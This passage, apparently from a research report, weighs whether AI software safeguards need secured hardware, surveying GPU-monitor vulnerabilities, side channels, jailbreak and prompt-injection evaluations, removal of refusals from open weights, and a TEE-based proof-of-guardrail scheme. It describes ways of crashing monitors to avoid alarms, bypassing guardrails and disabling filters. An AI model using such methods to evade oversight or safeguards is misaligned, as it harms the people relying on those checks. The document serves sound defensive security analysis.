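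Monitoring tools can have security flaws. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter collects GPU readings and serves them over a network. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, listed a flaw in the exporter with a severity of 8.2 out of 10. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, an attacker could crash the exporter without logging in, which would hide the GPUs' activity from their operator and might slow other work on the same machine. The security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers whose exporters were open to the internet, hundreds of them vulnerable to the flaw. NVIDIA has released a fix.

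A similar tool from AMD had a more serious problem. AMD confirmed that its exporter accepted connections from unauthenticated remote users by default. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026) rates the flaw 9.2 and says it could let an attacker change the GPU's configuration. A monitor should therefore have permission to read the hardware but not to control it. A verifier should also investigate missing readings, since otherwise crashing the monitor would be the easiest way to avoid an alarm.

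### Monitoring and confidentiality

Anyone who could reach the open exporters could see which GPUs an organisation had and how busy they were. More detailed readings can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Other attacks reconstructed users' text from which sub-networks were active in a mixture-of-experts model. A probe that lets a regulator recognise training might therefore also help someone steal the model or read private text, such as a patient's medical letter.

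NVIDIA's confidential computing mode disables the performance counters that profiling tools use, because they could reveal what a protected program is doing. This rules out monitors that need detailed profiles. NVML's readings are much coarser, but the driver that supplies them runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so a cloud provider can't read them without the customer's help, and a dishonest customer could falsify them. The customer could run an approved monitoring program and include it in the attestation report, which would let the provider check the program without seeing the prompts or weights. This arrangement depends on the security of the trusted execution environment.

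An external probe avoids the access problem because a GPU still draws current in confidential mode. For the same reason, confidential mode can't stop the probe from picking up sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because nine readings a second contain no weights, prompts or training data. This is reasonable at such a low rate, though the readings still show when a company is training and how heavily it uses its chips. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded current about ten million times faster, so their method raises much greater privacy concerns.

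The detectors don't appear to need such detailed measurements. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, and the simulated facility meter worked with two readings a second. A verifier could therefore agree to a slow probe, process the signal on a sealed device that both sides have inspected, and let only the alarms leave the building. Slower sampling should reduce the risk of leaks, but none of these studies measured how much an attacker could still learn at the lower rates.

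## Whether software defences need secured hardware

AI companies protect their models mainly with software. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests and surround it with filters that check prompts and replies. Some developers who publish their weights also try to make the refusals hard to remove. One argument for putting secured hardware beneath all this goes as follows:

1. Software defences such as refusal training, filters and resistance to fine-tuning fail against determined attackers.
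2. Any such defence works only if its code and weights run unaltered.
3. Whoever controls the machine can alter them.
4. Software defences are therefore insufficient without secured hardware.

The argument combines two ways a defence can fail. A filter can run as its developer wrote it and still miss a dangerous request, or somebody with access to the machine can switch it off. Secured hardware helps only against the switching off. If filters missed every request that mattered, proof that they were running would be of little use. Claiming that software defences always fail therefore weakens the case for secured hardware, which is stronger if those defences work fairly well.

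### Defences tested one at a time

Users can jailbreak a model with prompts, without altering its weights. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for the user. Many published defences against both look strong because their developers tested them on a fixed list of old attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in a competition with more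 than 500 entrants also found hundreds of ways past these two defences.

The team gave its attackers ample computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort this would take. It also tested each defence alone, whereas large AI companies combine several. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that bypassed all eight injection defences it tested, and adds that few researchers have tried adaptive attacks on web-browsing agents.

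Some software defences have held up in testing. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for passwords and similar secrets, which a program can search for. A simple filter would probably do much worse against dangerous advice, because such advice has no fixed wording.

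Developers of AI agents similarly put a monitor outside the model to approve or block its actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such monitors against attackers who know the monitors' rules. It treats the monitors' ability to withstand such attacks as an open question.

### Layered safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of malicious requests. By late 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The effort required varied widely, rising from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests were for biological misuse, which companies defend against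 most heavily. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and AISI attributes the improvement mostly to the effort companies put into their safeguards.

Results from 2026 don't show a clear further rise in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's documentation by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI says it fixed the ones AISI reported. It also used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for such jailbreaks automatically. These tests covered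 cybersecurity, so their times are not directly comparable with the seven hours for biology. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The best results for layered defences come from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four leading models in July. The attacks combined publicly known techniques, chosen at random for 1,000 attacks and by experts for another 500. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

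| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are statistical lower bounds. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still work (at 95% confidence). Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. This may explain why FAR.AI's toolkit did not break the released GPT-5.6, although AISI's experts broke versions of it before launch. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that finding no universal jailbreak in these tests does not certify a model as secure. But the results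 show that companies can make cheap, widely available attacks fail. Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the prompt, the model's reasoning and the reply, so that one can catch what another misses.

Developers' own figures have improved too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of the defence against indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, an attacker needs

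$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-q)}$$

attempts for an even chance of at least one success. This gives about 18 attempts at the old rate and 330 at the new one. The improvement is large, but an automated attacker could still make 330 attempts quickly unless the company noticed and blocked the account. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they might need fewer.

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what it lets people do. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, because Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company knew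 of no universal jailbreak for the model at the time, but thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks by severity and by how easily people can find and use them. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

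The claim that software defences fail against determined attackers is therefore broadly right about experts with time to spare, but some safeguards cost $58 to break while others withstand every attack in a large toolkit. Secured hardware would not change any of these results, because a model inside a trusted execution environment gives the same reply to a jailbreak as it would on an ordinary server.

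### When attackers have the weights

AISI found that someone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals with basic techniques and can disable its separate filters. The developer can't fix this, because it doesn't host that copy of the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI researcher says that some providers' latest closed models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, but that there has been much less progress in defending models whose weights attackers can manipulate directly.

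Some researchers train models so that their refusals survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. They call this tamper resistance, although it involves no physical protection. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two known attacks can bypass such defences without fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge is still in the weights. The paper proposes including one of these attacks in the safety training. This made both that attack and fine-tuning less successful, but the paper does not present it as a complete solution.

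It is hard to tell which of these defences works best because each team chooses its own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and starts to address it by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models trained this way and found no earlier study in which models had resisted as much adversarial fine-tuning. AISI calls the evidence for this approach early and says it is unclear how precisely developers can target the right material. An attacker who has the missing material and enough computing power could presumably still teach it to the model.

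Data filtering is also a partial exception to the claim that a defence works only if nobody alters it. An operator can remove a model's refusals or disable a filter in minutes, but has to find another source for knowledge that was left out of the training data. Data filtering may be the most useful defence for models whose weights are already public, because secured hardware can't protect a file that anyone can download and run on an ordinary machine.

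### Who can switch a defence off

Most other defences depend on whoever runs the model, because even an ordinary setting can affect how well it resists attacks. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a security vendor's test of 15 closed models, found that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points. Users can't usually see this setting, and an operator might turn it off to save money. Other people's programs can also alter a running model, for instance by flipping bits in its memory, as GPUThor does.

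But the model's operator doesn't have to control every defence. A company that rents a model can check the replies on its own server, and a developer can put its filter on another team's machine. OpenAI also analyses usage afterwards to find and stop abuse. An intruder on the model's server can't turn these defences off, so they offer some protection without secured hardware. They stop working if the intruder copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

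Secured hardware is most useful when the potential attacker runs the machine. Attestation can then reveal a missing filter or a substituted model, and stolen encrypted weights are useless if the key is withheld. OpenAI's system card describes encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of Astra, so the company evidently doesn't rely on the model's refusals to prevent harm if the weights are stolen.

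Software defences need secured hardware most when a model is deployed on a customer's premises. Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds a filter that stops the hospital's staff from using the model for anything except medical letters. On an ordinary server, an administrator could bypass the filter or copy the weights. A scheme such as the Weight Custody Manifest could make the model key depend on the filter, but current TEEs are weakest in this setting because the hospital could open the server and use an attack such as TEE.fail or DDRop.

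Secured hardware also becomes more valuable as software defences improve. Suppose an attacker has a probability u of succeeding through prompts and a probability o of succeeding by taking over the machine. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1-u)(1-o).$$

If o is 20%, for example, the total with weak safeguards (u = 50%) is 60%, and hardware that completely blocked the takeover would reduce it only to 50%. With strong safeguards (u = 5%), the same hardware would reduce the total from 24% to 5%. An attacker who can find a jailbreak for $58 has little reason to bribe a technician or solder a circuit board. An attacker who would have to spend more than $14,000 on a jailbreak might consider a hardware attack, since an interposer costs far less. However, the attacker would also need access to the server and considerable skill.

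| Attack | What software does | What secured hardware adds | What neither stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks the model | Refusal training and filters raise the cost | Nothing | New jailbreaks by skilled attackers |
| A web page or email contains hidden instructions | Training, limits on what an agent may do, checks on its output | Nothing | Instructions that the checks miss |
| An operator removes a filter or changes the model | Outside tests of replies may detect large changes | Attestation reveals altered software and can block the model key | Mistakes by an approved filter |
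| An intruder takes over the host and copies the weights | Access controls, encryption on disk | Keeps keys and memory from the host | Flaws in the chip or the approved software |
| Someone fine-tunes stolen or public weights | Special training or data filtering slows the attacker | Makes theft harder, but cannot protect public weights | Retraining with enough data and computing power |
| A customer opens a server on its own premises | Very little | Tamper detection and erasure of keys | A state with a specialised laboratory, and much cheaper attacks on ordinary TEEs |
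| Another program flips bits in memory | Checks of weights and activations | Error correction, separation of customers | Some errors with several flipped bits |

### Proof-of-guardrail

The clearest example of combining a software safeguard with secured hardware is proof-of-guardrail. A guardrail is a program that checks what an AI agent does or says. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) presented the method in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a paper at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The researchers, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, wanted to let users verify that a particular guardrail had checked a particular response.

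Suppose a small company runs a medical chatbot and says that it screens every answer with a well-known open-source guardrail. The company doesn't want to publish its own instructions to the chatbot, so users can't inspect the whole system. Under Jin and colleagues' design, it puts the guardrail g inside a public program f, which handles everything that goes into and out of the agent. A TEE loads f and records its measurement m. Only then does the company load its private agent A, which the measurement doesn't cover. For a question x, the program produces the response r and a commitment d:

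$$r = f(x, A), \qquad d = \text{Hash}(x \,\|\, r).$$

The TEE signs m and d together. The user checks the signature, compares m with the measurement of the published program, and hashes the question and response to confirm that they match d. If all three checks pass, they show that the response came from the program containing the guardrail, without revealing A.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran the agent as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. Verification failed as intended in all ten trials with an altered guardrail, all 100 with an altered attestation and all 100 with an altered response. These trials confirm that the checks work, but don't test whether an attacker could break the TEE.

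The guardrails and the agent took 25–38% longer inside the TEE. The reported average is 34%, although the four measurements average about 30%. Producing the attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave keeps its whole software environment in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a business could easily afford but a hobbyist might not.

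The main limitation is the quality of the guardrail. In the researchers' tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. A dishonest company can also study the open-source guardrail and practise until its agent gets harmful answers past it, and those answers would still carry a valid proof. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety, and recommend that users ask for guardrails that outside experts have tested.

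The unmeasured agent might also bypass the guardrail if f let it run commands inside the enclave, so the researchers suggest restricting it to text instructions. Their prototype called outside services for every model, including Llama Guard, which it reached through the reseller OpenRouter. The attestation therefore covers the code that sent a text to be checked, but not the model that checked it. A user would have to trust OpenRouter or ask for a guardrail that runs entirely inside a TEE.

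Users must also trust Amazon, because Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code and protect the signing keys. Trusting Amazon is reasonable when the suspect is a small company renting an Amazon server, but the scheme gives no protection against Amazon itself. Each proof also covers only one response. The company could run a second bot without the guardrail for people who never ask for proof, so the scheme works best if users' software rejects every response without a proof.

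### Missing comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of how well the same safeguard resists attack with and without secured hardware. Jin and colleagues ran their agent with and without it, but compared only speed and cost. One reason for the gap is that different researchers study different attackers. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers who study jailbreaks assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while those who study cryptographic inference assume a provider who wants to read the user's data. In the studies they surveyed, researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as attacks. A useful experiment would have one team attack a model first as a user and then as the machine's administrator, on both an ordinary server and a TEE. The user's attacks should give the same results on both servers, and the administrator's attacks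 would show how much more time and money an attacker needs to spend against the TEE.

Much of the evidence currently comes from chip makers and from vendors such as OPAQUE, Anjuna and Confidential.ai, which all have products to sell. Their performance figures and product descriptions are useful, but their claims about how much customers need secured hardware deserve more caution. Their admissions of limits are more persuasive, since they have no commercial reason to exaggerate them. For example, Asad and colleagues at Confidential.ai describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", meaning that it identifies what is running but doesn't show how it will behave. Companies that test or sell software safeguards have commercial interests too, and OpenAI and Anthropic both report on their own models. The most independent evidence comes from AISI and FAR.AI on jailbreaks, and mostly from university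 researchers on broken TEEs.
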